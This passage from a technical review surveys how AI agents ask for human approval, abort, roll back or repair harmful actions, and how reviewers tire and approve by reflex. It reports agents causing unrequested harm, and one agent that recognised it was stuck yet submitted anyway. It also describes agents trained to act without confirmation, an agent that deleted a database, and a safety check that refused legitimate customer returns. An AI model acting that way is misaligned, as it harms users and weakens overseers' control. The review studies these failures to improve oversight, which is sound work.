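The study has important limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and they knew they were being evaluated, although not on what. People protecting their own company's database would probably be more careful. The study also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's earlier test suggests that auto mode raises few false alarms, but it used different commands. Anthropic also makes the product and had an interest in the result. The gap between 13.6 and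 89 percent is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, but the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions differently in the two modes.

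### Independent evidence and criticism

Yan's study is more favorable to human review. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance that allowed, prohibited or required approval for four kinds of action. Based on Yan's figures, the people who approved each action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, compared with about 54 percent for the automated reviewer. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the result is very different from the gap in Anthropic's study.

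The two studies gave people very different tasks. Yan's participants judged a short list in which more than a third of the actions were excessive, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. People probably review much better when problems are common and the session is short, but sessions with coding agents are usually long and problems in them are rare.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. Participants who wrote their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

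There is also evidence of habituation outside the laboratory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Written comments fell by 22 percent between each person's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it.

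Critics have focused on the decision to make auto mode the default. Vonk (2026) had already chosen auto mode for personal use, but objects in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who have never thought about the risk. Yan cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. This matches the weakness Anthropic found in its own classifier. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

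Organizations that rely on human review can test it by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The paper also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval, which rules out a developer in a hurry to finish a task. The modeling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that asking more often can make an agent less safe once reviewers tire, which affects where to set the switching threshold.

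### Robots that call for help

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021), a robot learns a task by imitating a person. When it needs help, it hands control to a human supervisor, as *Recovery RL* had suggested. The supervisor steers the robot out of trouble, and those actions become new training examples.

Two conditions trigger a handover. One is novelty. The researchers train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the data, and if the copies propose very different actions, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation. The other is risk, which they define as

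risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. The robot learns Q with almost the same recursion as Recovery RL's safety critic, but with success in place of a violation. Risk here therefore means the risk of not finishing. A robot that is harmlessly stuck calls for help, while one that is about to finish the task by knocking something over may not.

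The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as at 1 percent of steps. The program then sets the risk threshold so that 1 percent of the situations the robot has already visited lie above it. With 1,000 past situations, the ten riskiest would trigger a request. The program sets the novelty threshold in the same way. In one test, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent.

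A budget controls how often the robot interrupts the user, not how much danger it accepts. If the robot moves to a more hazardous environment and the program recalculates the thresholds for it, the risk threshold rises, and the robot accepts risks that would previously have triggered a request.

Returning control to the robot requires stronger evidence than taking it away. The robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and the risk must be below the median of past situations. This makes each intervention longer but keeps control from passing back and forth.

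In a simulated test of the method, a robot arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder. After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 when a person had watched throughout training and decided when to step in. However, it received about twice as many human actions per training episode as the robot with a constant observer, which may explain part of its advantage. Removing either trigger reduced the method's successes without help to 49. When the robot trained with both triggers could still ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

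In a further test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and interrupted the player 7.9 times. With the next-best method that let robots request help, they completed 5.1 tasks and interrupted 10 times. Players also found 33 matching pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 with the other method. Well-chosen requests for help can improve both the robots' work and the supervisor's.

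These results don't transfer directly to permission prompts. A user can click "approve" by reflex, but a person who takes over has to look at the situation and choose an action. This takes more effort, which keeps the person engaged.

### What theory can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked whether an agent can become self-sufficient without ever making an irreparable mistake. In their model, the agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t. The chance of getting through all the steps is then

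μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

Small risks accumulate over many steps because the chances of surviving each step multiply. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The researchers therefore compare the agent's overall chance of survival with the mentor's and call the difference regret. They want both regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

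The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so it has to generalize from the mentor's answers. The researchers assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′, and L is a constant. If the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ in x, the loss of safety is at most L times the distance.

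The paper's first theorem shows that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help at a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the correct action in another.

Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, but the agent asks only 1,000 questions. It then asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of the roughly 900,000 steps in those sections. With L = 1, the average wrong guess in the proof's construction carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

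The second theorem gives a positive result under the added assumption that the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor. It also asks whenever it proposes an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and asking about unprecedented actions keeps each mistake small. Together they make both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

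The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/6), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, the bound is 10 percent. With ten numbers, it shrinks like T^(−1/42) and is still 72 percent after a million steps. Describing a language-model agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers. These are upper bounds, so an agent might ask less often.

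The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy for agents that use tools. Two directories can have nearly the same name, size and age even though only one has a backup. The guarantee applies only if the description of the situation places such cases far apart.

The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, who answers every question. If the mentor's own choices are unsafe, an agent that matches them is unsafe too. The mentor also chooses the action instead of approving the agent's proposal, so the model covers handovers and gives no assurance about a user who approves 97 percent of requests.

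The original model measures the agent's performance on the situations that actually arise, which leaves out the harm of steering into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to environments that an action can change permanently. There, too, an agent can earn nearly as much reward as the theory's benchmark while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

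### Training agents to ask

Language-model agents often fail to ask the user questions even when they have a tool for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and added three to five gaps to each, such as missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a person simulated by another language model, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

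| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 percent when it had to ask. Scores fell this far partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only about 14 percent of attempts. Newer models have come out since, but these models' failures are still instructive. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, much like the agents that recognized a risk and took it.

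Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because most of the gaps became apparent only during the work, as the danger does on the full disk. When Claude could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent.

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller open-weight model, to ask better questions. Each question that addressed a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one cost 0.1. At the end, the model also received the fraction of gaps it had found. Counting only the points for individual questions, asking pays if the chance p of addressing a gap satisfies

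0.3p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 0.25.

In a task with four gaps, finding one adds another 0.25 points at the end, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15 percent. The reward therefore encourages the model to ask even when the question will probably be useless. That may help a model that asks too little, but a designer who values the user's time more could raise the penalty.

After training, the model asked more relevant questions, resolved a larger share of the gaps, and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask. But each test used only 30 tasks, and the simulated person was always available and never gave a wrong answer.

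*SpeakRL* (2025) describes a similar approach in which a second language model scores the quality of each clarifying question. The trained model succeeded 80 percent more often than it had before training, and did about 5 percent better than Claude Sonnet 4. But training can also lead agents to act without confirmation, as researchers found in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) when they trained agents to serve users who describe their needs incompletely. Developers should therefore measure asking separately from task success.

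Most of this training teaches an agent to notice when it needs clarification about what the user wants, which is different from noticing that an action is dangerous. The administrator's request to free disk space may be clear, but the agent would still need to ask before deleting the directory.

*VeriOS* (2025) comes closer to having an agent ask about danger. The agent operates a device through the screen and first classifies each situation as normal or untrustworthy. It must ask the user if the situation is untrustworthy, for example because something unexpected has appeared, and otherwise it must act. After the user answers, it must act without asking again at that step. This prevents endless questions, but if the answer is unclear, the agent must still act in a situation it has judged untrustworthy.

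## Rolling back and repairing changes

Aborting and asking both leave the environment as it is, so neither undoes a harmful change the agent has already made. The agent has to roll the change back or, if that is impossible, repair the damage. *Recovery RL* acts earlier, because its switch hands over control before a violation. A rollback usually follows a step that has already run, so a way to undo the step must be in place before the danger appears. In the full-disk example, the agent has to copy the directory before deleting it, when the danger estimate may still be low.

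### Four ways to undo a change

The most direct way to undo a change is to restore a snapshot made beforehand. An agent can also run an inverse action, such as moving a file back out of the trash. Both are forms of rollback. Compensation, such as a refund, offsets a change without removing it, and repair limits the harm when the other methods are not enough.

| What the agent did | Restore a saved state | Run an inverse action | Compensate | Repair |
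|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | Works if a copy exists | Works from the trash, but not after `rm` | Supply an older version | Rebuild the contents from other documents |
| Sent an email | Cannot reach the recipient's copy | Rarely possible after delivery | Send a correction | Change a password that the email revealed |
| Made a payment | Makes the books wrong, because the money has still moved | Cancel it while it is pending | Get a refund, minus any fee | Ask the bank to trace the money |
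| Changed a price in a database that others have since read | Brings back the price but erases newer entries | Brings back the price alone | Credit customers who paid too much | Find and redo work based on the wrong price |

Restoring a snapshot can do new harm when other people use the same system. Suppose an agent changes one price in a shop's database at noon and somebody notices at one o'clock. Restoring a snapshot from just before the change brings back the old price but erases an hour of orders. Changing only the price back keeps the orders, although it doesn't correct invoices that have already gone out.

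Programmers face the same choice in Git, a program that records versions of code. `git reset --hard` returns files to a recorded version and discards all unrecorded edits to them, including the user's. `git revert` undoes one recorded set of changes and leaves the rest in place. An agent that records its own edits separately can therefore remove them later without losing the user's work, unless someone has since edited the same lines.

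An agent may also need to undo changes to its memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that information from a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. For example, an agent that corrects a price but keeps a summary containing the wrong one may use the wrong price again later. The 435 works they surveyed focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how they recover from errors in it.

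### Looking for a way back before acting

Database engineers have had a systematic form of compensation, the saga, since 1987. Each step of a long task has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel, and a later step fails, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. SagaLLM, a recent agent system, prepares the compensating steps while it plans the task and runs them if something fails.

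*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that blocks a tool call before it runs if the check cannot find an adequate sequence of actions to undo the call. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how to reverse its effect. Each entry takes one of five forms, and each form has a score.

| How the effect can be undone | Example from an airline's booking system | Score |
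|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | None | w |
| The same tool reverses it while a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it at a cost | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w · (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It reaches somebody outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

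Here w is the writer's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss is what compensation fails to restore. Canceling and rebooking a flight counts as compensation, because the new booking gets a different reservation number.

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR reads the current state of the database. It then works backward from the last call and looks up a way to undo each one. The score of the whole sequence π is the score of its weakest step u:

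φ(π) = min φ(u)

If this score is below 0.80, or if any call can't be undone, POLAR blocks the proposal and sends a fixed refusal. For example, suppose an agent proposes changing a customer's bags and flights. The bag change scores 0.99. The flight change has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, and POLAR blocks both changes. If the loss were 0.1, the flight change would score 0.855 and both would go ahead.

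Taking the minimum makes sense because a single irreversible step prevents a full return. The decision doesn't use a language model, so anyone can trace a refusal to a particular entry. However, POLAR never runs or simulates the undo sequence, so it approves calls without testing whether they can be undone. If the person who wrote the entries forgot that a tool also emails the customer, POLAR could approve an irreversible call.

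The score also measures only whether an action can be undone, not whether it is appropriate. For example, a refund a customer requested may be appropriate even though it is irreversible.

### POLAR's mixed results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models on 50 tasks in each setting, three times per task. The table shows the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with POLAR.

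| Model | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 |

POLAR helped the four weaker models on the airline tasks and hurt the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, it cut the stronger models' scores by more than half. Results on the telephone company tasks were mixed, with three models improving slightly.

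The losses at the shop probably come from refusing customers' legitimate requests. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there, because the entries for those tools list effects outside the system. With gpt-oss-120B alone, it blocked 150 attempts to return an order.

The gains at the airline may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. Kang and colleagues also tried a version that accepted only exact inverses. It blocked nearly every change, because the airline has no exact inverses. This version raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. Weak agents probably make many wrong changes to bookings, so almost any rule that blocks changes improves the score. The safety scores in the quitting experiments of Bonagiri and colleagues had a similar problem.

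The threshold matters a great deal in the airline setting. Among logged decisions where POLAR had at least one candidate recovery path, 37 percent had one that scored 0.80 or more, while all had one that scored at least 0.50. The researchers did not measure task rewards at other thresholds.

When an agent has no way to undo an action, asking the user may be better than refusing. POLAR has a mode that asks in this situation, but the researchers withheld its results because their records conflicted.

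### When later work depends on the undone step

Restoring even a complete snapshot can be a mistake. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used outdated calendar data. The software can restore the state from before that subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already been sent, and they may name a time that the new run rules out.

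DART therefore checks whether a local restore, which takes back one subtask and keeps the rest, would still be valid. It works in four stages:

1. It identifies which subtask failed, and on which occasion if the subtask ran more than once.
2. It determines the points in that subtask from which work could safely resume. At such a point, the results that the subtask passes on must be complete, repeating the work must not reopen other subtasks, and the rules on side effects must allow a return.
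3. It links saved states, called checkpoints, to the subtask. One marks its start and others mark the safe points.
4. It restores the latest checkpoint that passes two further tests. No completed later subtask may have used the output that the restore would undo, and the restore may not cross a forbidden side effect.

DART checks whether a change was used later by relying on a record of what each subtask reads and writes. A similar record would be needed to identify who had relied on a wrong price in a database.

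If no checkpoint passes, DART blocks the local restore and reruns the whole task. A complete rerun is safe only if repeating the steps does no harm, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe but wasteful. In the calendar example, a rerun could send a second set of invitations without withdrawing the first. The agent would also have to compensate by canceling the old invitations and explaining the change.

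### How well DART's checks worked

DART was tested on failures injected into three kinds of task run by language models: navigation, filling in a schedule form, and diagnosis. In 21 of the cases, the agent had already committed work that the recovery had to preserve. Each case was run five times. DART recovered every time, while restarting the failed subtask never worked. A complete rerun also worked but repeated many more actions.

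| Task | Actions repeated by a complete rerun (median) | Actions repeated by DART (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | 1 |
| Schedule form | 29 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | 2 |

On the schedule form, DART also cut the median recovery time from 35 seconds to about 1 second. In further tests with five model families, it succeeded every time except on a navigation case with a GPT model, where it succeeded in 80 percent of runs.

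DART did well largely because it rolled back less far. In one schedule case, the agent had already submitted the form and only the final display step had failed. Restarting the subtask would have meant going back past the submission, but DART resumed from a checkpoint after the submission and repeated one action. When a failure came before the agent had committed anything, DART repeated as many actions as a simple restart of the subtask would have.

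Yang and colleagues also built a system for comparison on LangGraph, an agent framework that already saves checkpoints. The comparison system failed on the schedule cases with committed work but matched DART on the navigation cases. In this comparison, therefore, only the schedule cases provide evidence that ordinary checkpoints are insufficient.

The researchers examined 47 recovery attempts from five kinds of task to check DART's decisions. DART had allowed 35 and blocked 12, and they found no mistakes in either group. But with only 35 allowed attempts in the sample, the true share of allowed attempts that are unsafe could be as high as about 8 percent. The researchers also wrote both the rules for each subtask and the checks that defined a mistake, without independent reviewers.

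DART needs a visible sign of failure, such as an error message, a timeout or a missing input. Outdated calendar data may produce none of these, so the system can't act until something else reveals the mistake. By then, more work may depend on that data.

### Going back on a phone

An agent that operates apps by tapping the screen usually cannot save an app's state. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) separates three operations that people often call rollback. In navigation recovery, the agent presses Back, Close or Home, then checks the screen to see whether it is back at a familiar point. In a restart, the test program begins the task again from its starting state. Restoring a checkpoint is possible only on emulators (simulated phones) that support it.

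PrecogUI saves a screenshot and a description of the layout before each action. These help the agent recognize where it was but cannot restore the app to that state. Recovery starts when the screen has changed substantially and a language model judges the result to be wrong.

| | AndroidControl-High | GUI-Odyssey | InterfereBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which recovery started | 12.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% |
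| Share of those that resumed successfully | 69.7% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Runs that needed a restart | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Recovery failed in nearly three out of ten runs that needed it, or about 4 to 5 percent of all runs. The tests left out purchases, messages and other actions with effects in the real world, so the success rate is little evidence of how well agents recover from those. Pressing Back may return the agent to the right screen without undoing what it did. For instance, a setting the agent switched off may stay off.

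It is hard to tell how much the recoveries helped the agent finish tasks. On tasks with pop-ups and other disturbances, adding PrecogUI's controller raised the success rate from 61.8 to 68.4 percent. But the controller also dismisses pop-ups and checks the result of each step, so recovery accounts for only part of the gain.

### Repair as a choice between plans

When an agent can't return to an earlier state, it has to decide what to fix and how thoroughly. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that installs a routine update from a software company's official server, which attackers have taken over. The update adds the computer to a network of hijacked machines that floods other sites with traffic. The agent could disconnect the computer, remove the malicious program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password.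 Disconnecting is fastest but leaves the program in place. Wiping the disk is thorough, but it stops all work for hours and, like disconnecting, can't undo the traffic the computer has already sent.

The researchers express the choice as an optimization problem:

π* = argmax E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

Here τ is a sequence of states and actions that starts in a harmful state and ends in state s_T. S_safe is the set of safe states, and R is a score for how good people consider the recovery. The best policy, π*, has the highest expected score among policies that end in a safe state. Recovery RL's recovery policy does not account for how people would like the recovery done.

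A state counts as safe once the agent has reduced the original harm as far as possible. After a data leak, a safe state may therefore be one in which strangers still have the data but no more can get out.

The formula also requires labeling states as harmful or safe. Li and colleagues assume that a perfect detector does this, and their prompts tell the agent that it has caused harm. Their results therefore show how an agent responds when it is correctly told about harm, but not whether it would have noticed the harm by itself.

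### What people want from a repair

To find out what makes a good recovery, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From the explanations, the researchers drew eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
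- how closely it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs the people affected
- whether it respects the user's choices

A larger group of 230 people then made 1,130 comparisons using these criteria. They tended to prefer fast, tightly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. The weight of each criterion varied by scenario. For example, informing and consulting people mattered more for mental health support, and speed mattered more for routing city traffic.

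Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they often disagreed. Cohen's κ was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people chose the two plans equally often, a κ of 0.15 would mean that they agreed about 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference in values, but some of it may come from hasty ratings or from plans that were almost equally good. Either way, a single model of what people want will often be wrong about a particular user. People also judged these plans as hypotheticals, and a quick fix may look better then than it would after the same harm happened again.

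### BackBench and the ten candidate plans

BackBench is a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. Each task starts after an agent has caused harm, such as losing data, costing somebody money or exposing private information. The tasks cover about 25 situations, each in two versions, one with a limit of 15 steps and the other with a limit of 50.

In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who can still open the spreadsheet, post it in the right channel and explain the mistake. Colleagues may have read the data in the meantime, and the agent can't undo that.

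The study compared three systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base agent started the task immediately. The other two first wrote ten candidate plans and chose one to follow. The second system had GPT-4.1 compare the plans in pairs using the eight criteria. The third used a reward model, a small language model trained on the 1,130 human comparisons to score each plan.

People watched pairs of complete recoveries and picked the better one. The researchers turned these choices into ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of Δ points corresponds to a probability of being preferred of

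1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The system with the reward model scored 120 points above the base agent, so people should prefer its recovery about 67 percent of the time. The system with GPT-4.1 scored 75 points above the base agent, which corresponds to 61 percent. The gains were largest with the 15-step limit, which leaves an agent few steps to spend on failed attempts.

The 45-point gap between the two planning systems means people would prefer the reward model's choice only about 56 percent of the time. The significance tests covered only the comparisons with the base agent, so this smaller advantage is less certain. The base agent had no prepared plan, so part of the 120 points may come from making a plan at all rather than from choosing well among ten.

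The ratings also measure only which of two recoveries people preferred, not how often either system removed the harm. An agent could rank first and still leave the spreadsheet open to the whole company in many runs.

### Returning to an intact state unaided

Agents in BackBench know that something has gone wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer return to an intact state without being told to. Two screens can look identical even though a hidden settings file has changed, so the paper's test, RETRACE, treats a state as restored if the screen matches and the same later actions lead to the same result as before.

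The test has four steps:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its recorded actions three times and keep the recording only if the task succeeds each time.
2. They return to a point partway through and have a copy of the agent go wrong on purpose, usually by one action.
3. The agent under test takes over and gets up to ten steps.
4. The program replays the rest of the original actions and checks whether the task succeeds.

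Agents rarely went back to an earlier state without instructions to do so. EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight model trained specifically for computer use, went back in fewer than 1 percent of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better but still had limited success. When the prompt told the agents to go back and described the state to restore, success rates rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. The agents evidently had some ability to go back that they didn't use unprompted, although even the best ones often failed when instructed to do it.

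RETRACE measures how often agents go back, so the low rates without instructions don't show that agents rarely fix their errors. Those agents were still trying to finish the original task, and one that corrected its mistake and moved on would not count as having returned. The test can also miss damage, since the replay would succeed even if the wrong action had deleted a file that the task never uses and the screen doesn't show.

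Accurate rollback helps agents recover from errors. In a separate experiment, the researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and replayed actions to return the computer to an earlier point. Retrying from just before the first error succeeded more often than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts.

The benefit shrank when the agents had to restore the state themselves. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over two runs.

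| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. The best result came from giving Qwen3.5-9B the record of the task only up to the target state, which raised its success rate from 39.4 to 44.3 percent over three runs.

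Agents often carried on as if a failed rollback had worked. One scrolled through what it took to be a list of fonts, although a terminal window now covered the screen. An agent should therefore check that a rollback worked before continuing. Where possible, software outside the agent should do the restoring, which is safer still. Replit's platform did this when it rolled back the deleted database.

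Rolling back perfectly also restores the conditions that led to the mistake. Bang and colleagues had to add randomness to EvoCUA-32B's choices because it would otherwise have repeated the same action each time it resumed. PrecogUI instead temporarily bars the action that failed.

### Training agents to revert changes

The usual training of computer-use agents may make them worse at going back. In RETRACE, the two models with specialized training gained the least from instructions to return. Bang and colleagues suspect this is because those models were trained on recordings that only move forward toward a finished task. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the models also differ in size and origin.

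The researchers propose training on examples that each contain a faulty state, the state to restore, and the actions that lead from the first to the second. RETRACE could produce many such examples because it creates faulty states on purpose, much as Recovery RL did with collisions. Li and colleagues also suggest training agents to backtrack, but their reward model only chooses among plans and doesn't change the agent.

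Restoring a state is probably an easier goal to train for than repairing harm well. People agreed more on whether an agent in RETRACE had restored the target state (κ = 0.45) than on which repair plan was better (κ = 0.15). A program can also check a restored state by replaying the remaining actions.

However, replay alone would be an incomplete reward, because an agent could discard the user's edits in the same folder and still pass the test. A better reward would check both that the agent's own changes are gone and that everyone else's remain. Training would then have to include other people's edits, because when only the agent changes files, `git reset --hard` has the same result as carefully reversing its own edits, and the agent has no reason to learn the careful method.

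## Setting the switching threshold

*Recovery RL* tuned the switching threshold, ε, separately for each task. A designer who can roughly estimate how bad harm and interruptions would be can calculate the threshold directly from those estimates.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and L the loss if it does. Using the fallback costs c, whether or not the danger was real, and prevents a share ρ of the harm. The expected costs are then

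continue: q · L

switch: c + (1 − ρ) · q · L

Switching is cheaper when

q > c / (ρL).

Suppose that in the full-disk example, losing the customer records costs $10,000, a question takes $5 of the administrator's time, and aborting costs $50 in unfinished work but prevents all the harm. If the administrator catches 80 percent of dangerous commands, asking beats continuing when q exceeds 5/(0.8 × 10,000), or about 0.06 percent. Aborting beats asking when 50 < 5 + 0.2 × 10,000 × q, or when q exceeds 2.25 percent.

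Both thresholds change if the administrator catches only 13.6 percent, like the testers in Anthropic's study. Asking is then worthwhile only from an estimated danger of 0.37 percent, and aborting becomes the better choice at just 0.52 percent.

| Danger q | Administrator catches 80% | Administrator catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | Continue | Continue |
| 0.06% to 0.37% | Ask | Continue |
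| 0.37% to 0.52% | Ask | Ask |
| 0.52% to 2.25% | Ask | Abort |
| Above 2.25% | Abort | Abort |

Each fallback therefore needs its own threshold, and the threshold for aborting depends on how well asking works. When the danger is 1 percent, asking the inattentive administrator has an expected cost of about $91, compared with $50 for aborting and $100 for continuing.

With these costs, asking is never the best choice if the administrator catches less than 10 percent of dangers (the cost of asking divided by the cost of aborting). Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Setting the threshold too low can therefore make asking a poor choice, because the extra questions make the answers worse.

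The loss also differs between actions. If the agent has saved a copy of the directory and a wrong deletion costs only $20 to undo, the threshold for asking the attentive administrator rises from 0.06 percent to 31 percent. ρ can also be negative, as in the half-finished price migration described earlier. Aborting there raised the danger from 0.3 to 0.9, so ρ = 1 − 0.9/0.3 = −2, and no danger estimate would justify aborting at that point. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a monitor should estimate both how likely the run is to fail and whether acting differently now would change the outcome.

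*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for the special case in which the person never makes a mistake. The model should then hand over a decision when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking the person and L is the loss from a wrong decision. If asking costs $5 and a wrong decision loses $10,000, the threshold is 99.95 percent. The paper proves that this threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and that a systematic bias in either direction raises the cost.

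Perfect calibration is hard to achieve at such low probabilities. When the danger is 0.0625 percent, one proposal in 1,600 leads to harm, so a designer would have to observe about 16,000 similar proposals to see ten harmful ones.

### Methods that avoid pricing harm

Most designers don't know L or q that precisely, so they use one of several other methods. The table below lists these methods, along with calibration, which supplies the q that the cost rule needs.

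| Method | How it sets the threshold | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Try several values and keep the one with the best validation score | The score reflects real costs, and new tasks resemble the validation tasks |
| Zero level of a safety value | Switch when the best achievable safety margin reaches zero | The learned value has the right sign |
| Interruption budget | Pick the value that past scores exceeded as often as the user will tolerate | Future scores are spread like past ones |
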